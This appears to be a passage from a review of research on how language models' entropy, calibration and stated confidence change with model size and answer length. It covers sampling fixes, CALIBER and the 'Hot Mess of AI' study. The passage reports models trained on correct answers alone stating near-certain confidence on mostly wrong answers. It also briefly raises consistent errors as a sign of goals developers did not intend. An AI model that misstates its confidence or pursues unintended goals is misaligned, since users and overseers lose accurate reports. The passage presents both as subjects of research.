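|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 |

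Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), stories from a Reddit writing forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). It received the first 128 tokens of a human-written text and generated up to 1,024 more. For stories and solutions, it also received the writing prompt or programming problem.

These texts are well within the lengths used in training. The experiment therefore tests how models handle their own output, and it can't show what happens beyond the training length.

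Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly from the first token to the last. Entropy on the models' own texts started near the log loss and then climbed for every model family and dataset. On Wikipedia articles and stories, it climbed about as steeply in large models as in small ones, but on code it climbed less steeply in larger models.

To put a number on the effect of size, Cao and colleagues averaged the calibration error over all steps and fitted a power law, error ∝ N^b, where N is the parameter count. The straight lines fitted well on logarithmic axes. The exponent b differed between prose and code, and between older and newer families:

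| Families and text | Exponent b | Fall in error with 10 times the parameters | Increase in size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia, prose | about 0.0 | none | no increase is enough |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, prose | about −0.13 | 26% | about 200 times |
| Llama 2 and Pythia, code | about −0.2 | 37% | 32 times |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, code | about −0.35 | 55% | about 7 times |

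Even in the newer families, halving the error on prose would take more than a 144-fold increase in parameters, which is the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. In the maths experiments of Henighan and colleagues, models with a lower training loss also did better on harder problems. Here, large models predict human prose better than small ones, but this adds little to their stability.

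The exponents are less certain than the general pattern, partly because Llama 2 has only three sizes and Llama 3 only four. The researchers also generated the texts with the full models but calculated the probabilities with compressed 4-bit copies. Compression probably raised both entropy and log loss, so much of the error should cancel in the difference between them, though not necessarily equally at every size.

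Nobody knows why the newer families improve more with size. Cao and colleagues suspect the training data, particularly a late phase of training on cleaner, less varied text. They can't check, because only Pythia's training details are public.

### Derailment by rare words

Cao and colleagues use a simple model of text generation to explain why a language model with 70 billion parameters drifts almost as fast as one with 7 billion. Any large collection of text contains many words that occur only once. A language model has to give such words some probability, but it has hardly learned what follows them. Sooner or later it generates one, has to predict the next words from it, and drifts.

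In the simplified version, the model is trained on m tokens, each drawn independently, and stores how often each occurred. It then generates text by sampling from those training tokens. If it samples a token that occurred only once in training, all later tokens come from a "derailed" distribution with higher entropy.

Let q be the chance of drawing a token that derails the text at any one step. The probability that a text has derailed after t steps is about qt while qt is small, so average entropy rises linearly. If q = 0.0002 and derailment adds 5 nats of entropy, 18% of texts have derailed by step 1,000 and the other 82% are still fine, which makes average entropy 0.9 nats higher than at the start.

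The effect of more training data depends on how q changes with m. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the token of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A large α means that rare tokens make up little of the text. Leaving out constants, the argument has three steps:

1. In m training tokens, the token of rank i occurs about m / i^α times.
2. This number is close to 1 when i is close to m^(1/α). Much more common tokens occur many times, and much rarer ones usually not at all. The number of tokens that occur exactly once therefore grows in proportion to m^(1/α).
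3. Each of them makes up 1/m of the training text. The chance of drawing any one of them is therefore proportional to m^(1/α) / m, which is m^(1/α − 1).

Ten times the data cuts the risk of derailment by 54% when α = 1.5 (an exponent of −0.33), but by only 19% when α = 1.1 (an exponent of −0.09). More data makes some rare words familiar but also brings in new words that occur only once, and when α is close to 1, these new words almost offset the ones that became familiar.

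Cao and colleagues measured α as 1.5 for CodeContests, 1.114 for WritingPrompts and 0.918 for WikiText. For these values, the formula predicts exponents of −0.33, −0.10 and +0.09. It correctly predicts the main contrast, that calibration improved faster with size on code than on prose, and −0.33 is close to the −0.35 of the newer families.

Three datasets give the formula only limited support. Two of them are prose with similar results, so the test is effectively one comparison between prose and code, which differ in many ways besides word frequency. Any theory that predicts faster improvement on code would pass. The formula also predicts that the exponents for the two prose datasets differ by 0.19, but the experiments found about the same exponent for both. Cao and colleagues say that more datasets are needed.

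The inputs also have problems. The derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is impossible when α is below 1, so the WikiText prediction is best read as "no improvement". The researchers estimated α from the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset, although the theory is about the rarest. A real language model also doesn't draw words independently. Cao and colleagues reply that ideas and phenomena probably have a long tail of rare cases too, which is plausible but untested.

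Perhaps the most serious objection is that the formula is about the amount of data, while the experiment varied the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, but within a model family they often don't. The Pythia models, for example, were all trained on the same text, so the formula taken literally predicts no improvement with size. That matches the result on prose but not on code. A larger model may learn a rare pattern from fewer examples, but the simplified model behind the formula leaves this out.

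### What lower entropy costs

Language models rarely start producing gibberish in everyday use, because the software usually samples from a modified version of the model's distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature below 1 keeps every token but shifts probability towards the likely ones. All three make improbable tokens rarer, which reduces the risk that the text becomes incoherent.

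The price is a model that fits human text less well. Suppose people use one common word 60% of the time and each of 40 rare words 1% of the time, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. Its entropy and log loss are both 2.15 nats. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Temperature | Share of rare words in the model's text | Entropy | Log loss on human text |
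|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 1.20 | 2.26 |

The model now writes rare words half as often as people do, and its log loss is 0.11 nats higher. Top-k and top-p sampling can raise the log loss even more. Both methods set the probability of some tokens to zero, and the log loss is infinite if a person uses one of those tokens.

Cao and colleagues treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model can score well only if it gives some probability to everything people might write. Diversity is useful for generating many different attempts at a hard problem, or varied synthetic text for training another model. The researchers tried temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, which may explain why people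 use similar sampling settings for both.

Text with too little entropy is also poor. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts written by Qwen2.5-14B by their entropy. Excerpts below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as a long list of tropical storms. Those around 2.5 nats read fairly well, while those above about 5 nats were incoherent, including one that was a jumble of characters and bits of web code.

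Instruction tuning, like lowering the temperature, reduces H − L. It makes certain kinds of answers more likely, which lowers the entropy of the model's own text and raises its log loss on human text. A base model with too much entropy can therefore end up with too little, as the largest Qwen2.5 models did after instruction tuning. In that family, larger models changed more than smaller ones, but the pattern did not hold in every family. For Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, though Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software split that family's text into tokens.

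Other studies also find low entropy in models as people use them, although none measures the gap between H and L. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) links alignment training to a narrower range of continuations in Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the entropy of finished texts by extrapolating from contexts of one to six words. The estimates were about 0.57 to 0.62 per word for language models, 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for spoken. Many of the model texts were generated at temperatures well below 1, which accounts for at least part of the difference.

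Size has a clearer effect in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which measured how uncertain instruction-tuned models are while reading text. Models of around 2 billion parameters were about as uncertain on their own text as on other models' text. The difference grew with size, and models of around 70 billion parameters were 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token more certain on their own text. The experiment used answers to only 20 prompts and two or three models in each size group, and it did not test whether the effect grows with text length.

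### Calibration without the loss of diversity

An ordinary temperature setting adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, so it suppresses rare words whether they lead to a sensible sentence or to gibberish. Braverman and colleagues showed that a temperature applied to whole texts would avoid this. Their method raises the probability of each complete text to a power, chosen to give the lowest log loss on human writing, and rescales the results to sum to one over all possible texts.

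Raising the model's probabilities to the best power and rescaling them can't make log loss worse, because a power of 1 leaves the model unchanged. It also calibrates the model. At the best power, a small change in either direction no longer improves log loss, and this happens exactly when entropy and log loss are equal. The rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

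Cao and colleagues replaced the sum over all texts with a prediction. Their procedure adjusts the score of each candidate token according to its future entropy, meaning the total entropy of everything the model would write after it:

new score = (1 + a) × ln p(token) − a × future entropy

The software turns the new scores back into probabilities. Take two candidate tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and let a be 0.1. If the model's predicted entropy is 100 nats after the first token and 110 after the second, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%. A normal temperature setting would leave both at 50%.

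The procedure works backwards from the last token. For the last step, it chooses the value of a that minimises log loss on human text. For each earlier step, it first trains predictors of the entropy that follows, then chooses the value of a in the same way. Cao and colleagues proved that the adjusted model's log loss is never higher than the original's, even if the predictors are poor, and that its calibration error is small if the predictors are accurate.

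This method can't be run on a real language model because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 steps and 50,000 tokens. To train each one, the model would have to generate many continuations of many texts. The proof is still useful because it shows that calibration doesn't have to reduce diversity and identifies future entropy as the quantity that practical methods should approximate.

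In the simplest approximation, Braverman and colleagues adjusted each word's probability according to the model's uncertainty about the next word after it. In long texts generated by their smallest LSTM, this lowered uncertainty from the equivalent of 93 equally likely words by almost 20. The adjustment did not increase log loss, but its guarantee covers only the uncertainty one step ahead in human text, not the drift over a whole generated text.

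Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, looked four steps ahead. Their method, EPIC, multiplies each token's probability by exp(−a × entropy of the next few steps), with one value of a for each kind of task. Calculating this entropy for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so EPIC adds random noise to the scores, as a standard sampling trick does, and calculates the entropy only for tokens that could still have the highest score. Ahmed and Singh estimate that this takes about four such calculations per step.

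In their tests, the entropy of the generated text stayed close to the target. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare texts by each method with texts by min-p, a sampling method that drops tokens much less probable than the leading one. Self-BLEU measures how similar a method's stories are to one another, so lower values mean more variety:

| Sampling method | Stories preferred to min-p | Self-BLEU of stories | News summaries preferred to min-p | School maths problems solved |
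|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token every time | not tested | not tested | not tested | 79.3% |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 54% | 1.84 | 49% | 72.0% |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) | 51% | 1.92 | 52% | 74.4% |
| Min-p | – | 2.12 | – | 75.6% |
| EPIC | 58% | 1.55 | 56% | 85.4% |

EPIC did best in every column, and its stories were more popular and more varied, but the margins are small. The maths scores are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests the test had only 82 problems. In that case, EPIC solved five more than the method that always takes the most probable token, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

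EPIC also corrects in only one direction at a time. A positive value of a favours tokens that lead to predictable text, and a negative value favours tokens that lead to varied text. Ahmed and Singh found that the best value can have either sign, depending on the task, so one setting can't guard against gibberish and repetition at once. They don't name the language model they used or compare models of different sizes, so it is still unclear whether a larger model would need less correction on long texts.

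## Confidence in answers from language models of different sizes

Entropy describes how uncertain a model is about its next words, but people who ask a model a question usually care more about the probability that its answer is right. In experiments from 2022, larger language models were better calibrated on most tests. Later experiments have found no consistent trend, partly because the result depends on how researchers measure confidence and on the model's post-training. Few of these experiments vary both model size and answer length, so there is much less evidence on long answers than on short ones.

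### Three measures of confidence

To estimate a model's confidence in an answer, researchers can use the probabilities it computed for the answer's tokens, ask it to state a probability in words, or ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

Suppose a model has to work out the price of six £14 tickets after a £9 discount. It writes a 40-token solution that ends in the correct answer, 75. The measures might give these invented values:

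| Measure | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Product of all 40 token probabilities | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.97 |
| Probability of "75" after the written steps | 0.99 |
| Probability the model states | 0.95 |
| Share of 50 attempts that end in 75 | 0.82 |

The product is the probability of this exact wording. But the model could reach 75 in other ways, for example by writing "84 minus 9" instead of "take 9 from 84". If three other solutions that end in 75 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10, adding them to the product gives that answer a total probability of 0.82. A real model can produce far too many wordings to list, so researchers estimate the total by sampling. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer. At the same average probability per token, a 100-token solution would have a product of 0.05, even if it were just as likely to be right.

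Taking the geometric mean removes this effect of length, but the result mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. The probability of the final answer is also a flawed measure, because it is calculated given the earlier steps, even if they are wrong. A model that has mistakenly written "94 − 9 =" will assign 85 a probability close to 1.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared the measures on nine reasoning models and five sets of maths and general questions. These are the averages:

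| Measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Geometric mean over the final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated probability | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 other samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking, which is separate from calibration. If half of a model's answers are right, and it gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.45. The flat forecast described earlier has a perfect ECE but would have an AUROC of only 0.5.

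Researchers can often fix poor calibration afterwards, but poor ranking is much harder to fix. Zollo and colleagues adjusted the whole-response token probabilities to match how often pairs of samples agreed. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.197 to 0.069, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at about 0.65.

Agreement among sampled answers was the best measure of confidence overall, but it needs many samples and fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on maths and 0.144 on the other questions, possibly because a model repeats a false fact more consistently than a slip in arithmetic.

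### Larger models in 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each had trained on 850 billion tokens, so the larger models didn't benefit from more training text.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Each letter is a single token, so the model's probability for an answer isn't split among different wordings. But the format mattered a great deal. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

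The models then answered open questions and judged whether their own answers were true. With no examples in the prompt, the probabilities they gave for their answers being true clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though models of every size found large models' answers harder to judge than small models' answers. Seeing several other attempts at the same question also helped, though less for long answers (computer programs and worked maths solutions) than for short ones.

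Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They first trained these predictors on trivia questions and tested them on other tasks, then trained them on every task in the table except the school maths problems. The largest model had these scores:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, wider training |
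|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia was better at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly than at ranking trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the last-word task, it gave almost every question a low probability, although it could answer many of them. Giving every question a probability of 50% would have produced a better Brier score (0.25).

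Larger models generalized better to new tasks, with higher AUROC and usually better calibration, though calibration on these tasks was still often poor. On school maths problems, the model was mostly underconfident after training on a narrower range of tasks and overconfident after training on a wider range, although neither range included such problems.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) suggested that calibration improves with scale. On medical exam questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. But the two models differ in more than size, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

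### The effect of post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a standard reference for the claim that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make them less so, even when accuracy improves. Post-training did make GPT-4 more accurate in some respects. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, OpenAI found the base model only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but the post-trained model far better.

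The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose that option A is right for 70% of questions of some kind and option B for the other 30%. Log loss, which pretraining minimises, is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. In reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer, a model that chooses A with probability p earns an average of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

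This is highest at p = 1, so the training pushes the model towards certainty. Most benchmarks make this worse by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy.

Two experiments fit this explanation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with log loss. They were better calibrated than the third version, which was further trained to prefer some answers over others and was significantly miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 90% into 71%. They warned that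 more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

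### Size comparisons since 2025

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between 50 sampled answers to trivia and maths questions, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and size made little difference.

Kadavath and colleagues measured something different, so the earlier results do not necessarily contradict this one. Their multiple-choice test used the probability the model gave to a letter, which requires the model to understand lettered options. Smaller models may have been worse at using that format. A sampling test doesn't require this, because another program groups the model's answers by meaning.

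Larger models can also look better calibrated simply because they are more accurate. If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE equals its error rate, so it falls from 0.40 to 0.10 as accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, even though the model is no better at judging its answers. Among the overconfident models and settings that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that it could not exceed the error rate.

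Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, compared the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 family. They fine-tuned each on two classification tasks with inputs of about 25 tokens. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. ECE and the Brier score in this table are for the computed probabilities:

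| Task | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Mean computed confidence | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 7 | 85.5% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| Inference | 13 | 88.3% | 83.2% | 98.7% | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| Inference | 70 | 91.1% | 80.2% | 89.8% | 0.110 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 13 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 0.017 | 0.16 |
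| Paraphrase | 70 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 93.8% | 0.005 | 0.11 |

On inference, expected calibration error (ECE) rose steadily with model size. On paraphrases, the largest model was the best calibrated and the middle one the worst. Rai and colleagues concluded that size and calibration have no consistent relationship, and they found the same in BERT, an older family of language models.

The largest model's poor ECE on inference is less of a problem than it looks. Its average confidence was 10.9 points below its accuracy, which accounts for almost all of its ECE of 0.110. Temperature scaling could probably reduce this error because the model was consistently underconfident. The model also had the best Brier score on both tasks, though part of that advantage comes from its higher accuracy.

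Stated confidence improved with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model's average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy on both tasks. The two smaller models stated about 99% confidence regardless of the question, so these figures can't help a user pick out the wrong answers. Their computed probabilities varied much more, so the models had some information about their uncertainty that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

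These results come from one model family released in 2023, and Rai and colleagues don't report repeated fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on short labels may have affected how the models state a percentage. The study did not test longer outputs.

### Training models to state their confidence

Models can be trained to state their confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere reasoning models to state one probability before reasoning and another after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve such a problem, so the training compares the first probability with its success rate over several attempts. The second probability is about one particular answer, so the training compares it with whether that answer was right. The training rewards correct answers and a small squared error on each probability.

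The models trained on maths problems, then answered three sets of unfamiliar questions. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The table compares CALIBER with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, using the probability stated after the answer:

| Questions | Parameters | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE, answers only | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, answers only | AUROC, CALIBER |
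|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7 billion | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.503 | 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30 billion | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.627 | 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

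When training rewarded only correct answers, the 30-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) was within one percentage point of its error rate on all three datasets. So its stated confidence must have been almost 100% on nearly every answer, even on SimpleQA, where 95% of its answers were wrong.

With CALIBER, the larger model ranked its answers better on GPQA and TriviaQA and about equally well on SimpleQA. It was better calibrated on GPQA but worse calibrated on the other two. These differences can't be attributed to size, because the two models have different architectures. The larger model was also less accurate on TriviaQA, which would be surprising if the models differed only in parameter count. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, so training on maths gave them only limited protection on questions they mostly couldn't answer.

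The tests on maths problems show why ECE needs a second measure. One competing method, in which the model states a probability only before reasoning, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022. But its AUROC was 0.508, against 0.797 for CALIBER. The method had taught the model to give nearly the same probability for every problem.

### Longer answers and agent runs

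The experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues comes closest to varying both model size and answer length, because models of many sizes answered in a word, in a sentence or with written reasoning. For base models, one-sentence answers were as well calibrated as one-word answers, but written reasoning on maths problems made the models underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, agreement gives a confidence of 60%, even though the most common answer may be right on nearly all such problems. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems.

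Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining corrects miscalibrated answers only if the model can tell from the question which answers it is likely to give, so they don't think length itself is the cause. A base model that was right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident could reduce its log loss by making those answers slightly less likely, but it would have to start adjusting from the first token. To test this, they trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the model's own answers without writing any steps. Where the add-ons predicted the answers well, the models were well calibrated.

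If this explanation is right, models should stay calibrated on long answers with predictable conclusions but not on long calculations. Larger models might stay calibrated on somewhat longer calculations because they can predict more of the result in advance. The experiment did not test that, since it varied the style of the answer and not the number of steps in the problem.

Zollo and colleagues provide figures for agreement at five sizes of Qwen3, all of which reason before answering. The ECE here squares the gaps, so it isn't directly comparable with the other ECE figures:

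| Parameters (billions) | Mean accuracy | Mean response length, non-maths questions | ECE (squared gaps) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46% | 534 tokens | 0.081 | 0.852 |
| 1.7 | 62% | 1,181 tokens | 0.130 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 70% | 1,610 tokens | 0.140 | 0.819 |
| 8 | 73% | 1,741 tokens | 0.124 | 0.808 |
| 14 | 74% | 1,121 tokens | 0.120 | 0.820 |

Accuracy improved with model size, but calibration and ranking did not. The smallest model scored best on both and also wrote the shortest responses. This is weak evidence that longer responses harm calibration and ranking, because response length was not controlled. The smallest model also got many more questions wrong, and wrong answers that differ from one another are easy to spot by their low agreement. The 4-billion-parameter model was released later than the others, which makes the effect of size even harder to isolate.

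Reasoning can also make a model's confidence more accurate by giving it more evidence about its answer. On the unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model raised its stated confidence from its first estimate to its second by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right, and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small compared with the remaining errors.

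The agents described earlier were overconfident during long runs, but those results don't show how overconfidence changes with model size. Tuned models tend to trust their own output, which could contribute to this overconfidence because an agent's context is mostly its own earlier actions and conclusions.

Any comparison of model sizes on long runs must also separate confidence from accuracy. For example, two models might always report 99% confidence but have constant step accuracies of 0.99 and 0.999. On a single step, each model's confidence is within one percentage point of its accuracy. On a 100-step task, they succeed 37% and 90% of the time, so the first is overconfident by 62 points and the second by 9. The second model looks far better calibrated, although neither lowers its confidence for the longer task.

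## Whether larger models fail consistently or at random on long tasks

Comparing a model's repeated answers can expose a mistake only if the model's mistakes differ between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error changes between attempts and how much stays the same, then compared models of different sizes. They were interested in AI safety, and reasoned that a system that always fails in the same way may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, while one that fails in varying ways is more likely to cause accidents.

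In one study, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. Larger models' errors were also sometimes less consistent than smaller models', but a re-analysis from October 2026 suggests that on multiple-choice questions this difference came mostly from how consistency was measured.

### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers it four times. The total error in this table is the average squared distance from 10:

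| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Bias squared and variance always add up to the total error, and error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

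error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is a share, so it doesn't depend directly on the size of the total error. If a model's bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and its variance falls from 0.40 to 0.28, both kinds of error shrink, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times, for example from different seeds. Hägele and colleagues instead had one trained model attempt each task at least 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt, with three attempts per set. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and choosing tokens at random. It also depends on sampling settings such as temperature.

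The letters A to D can't be averaged, so the researchers treated each answer as a set of probabilities over the options and measured error by log loss. Bias is the log loss of the model's average probabilities, and variance measures how far the individual attempts are from that average. For a group of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error. They found similar trends with the Brier score.

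### Qwen3 on easier and harder questions

The main size comparison used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with thinking mode on. They answered 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the science questions in GPQA.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how long Qwen3-32B had reasoned about them. Models were less accurate on the groups with longer reasoning, so reasoning length served as a measure of difficulty. This measure doesn't match difficulty for people very well, since average reasoning length was much the same across the three hardest of GPQA's human difficulty ratings.

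Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As size increased, bias fell at about the same rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Error-incoherence therefore fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers acknowledge that the rise was noisy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. These families are less suited to the test because the models don't reason unless prompted. When a model gave an unreadable answer, they recorded equal probabilities for every option. This affected the log-loss and Brier results differently.

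RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper's results suggest error-incoherence tends to fall as models get larger. Gemma 3's fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest, and RobertM considers the increases in Qwen3 to be noise.

Sohl-Dickstein, senior author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments. He cited two others in which more capable systems had more incoherent errors. One was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, organisations, famous people and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The survey recorded opinions, so it isn't evidence about the effect of parameter count. The other was an experiment with small transformers, described below. In the revised blog post about the paper,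 Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. When Hägele and colleagues plotted error-incoherence against reasoning length, the line was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate. Larger models reasoned for about as long as smaller ones, so a difference in reasoning length can't be masking a large effect of size.

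They found the same pattern in three leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They also tested these models on SWE-bench, where a model edits code to solve real software problems and unit tests check the result. The errors were less consistent on problems where the models took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent with one another. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

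This comparison controls for the question, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that becomes unsure during an attempt may both reason for longer and settle on a less predictable answer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer argument could support more of them. The pattern would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

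The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the small benefit of majority voting on the running sums. There, all the votes on a turn were based on the same conversation, whereas Hägele and colleagues restarted each attempt from the original question. A chance mistake early in a run can lead to the same wrong total on every later vote in that run, but the mistake may not happen in the next run.

### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

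Hägele and colleagues also trained their own transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on a task with many steps. The models had to copy an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A is a fixed matrix that sets the surface's shape. The surface was a long, narrow valley that curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest.

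The optimizer took steps of a fixed length of 0.005. The researchers ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, producing about 80 million pairs of a position and the correct next step. They wrote these pairs as strings of digits and signs, and trained the models to predict the step from the position, one token at a time.

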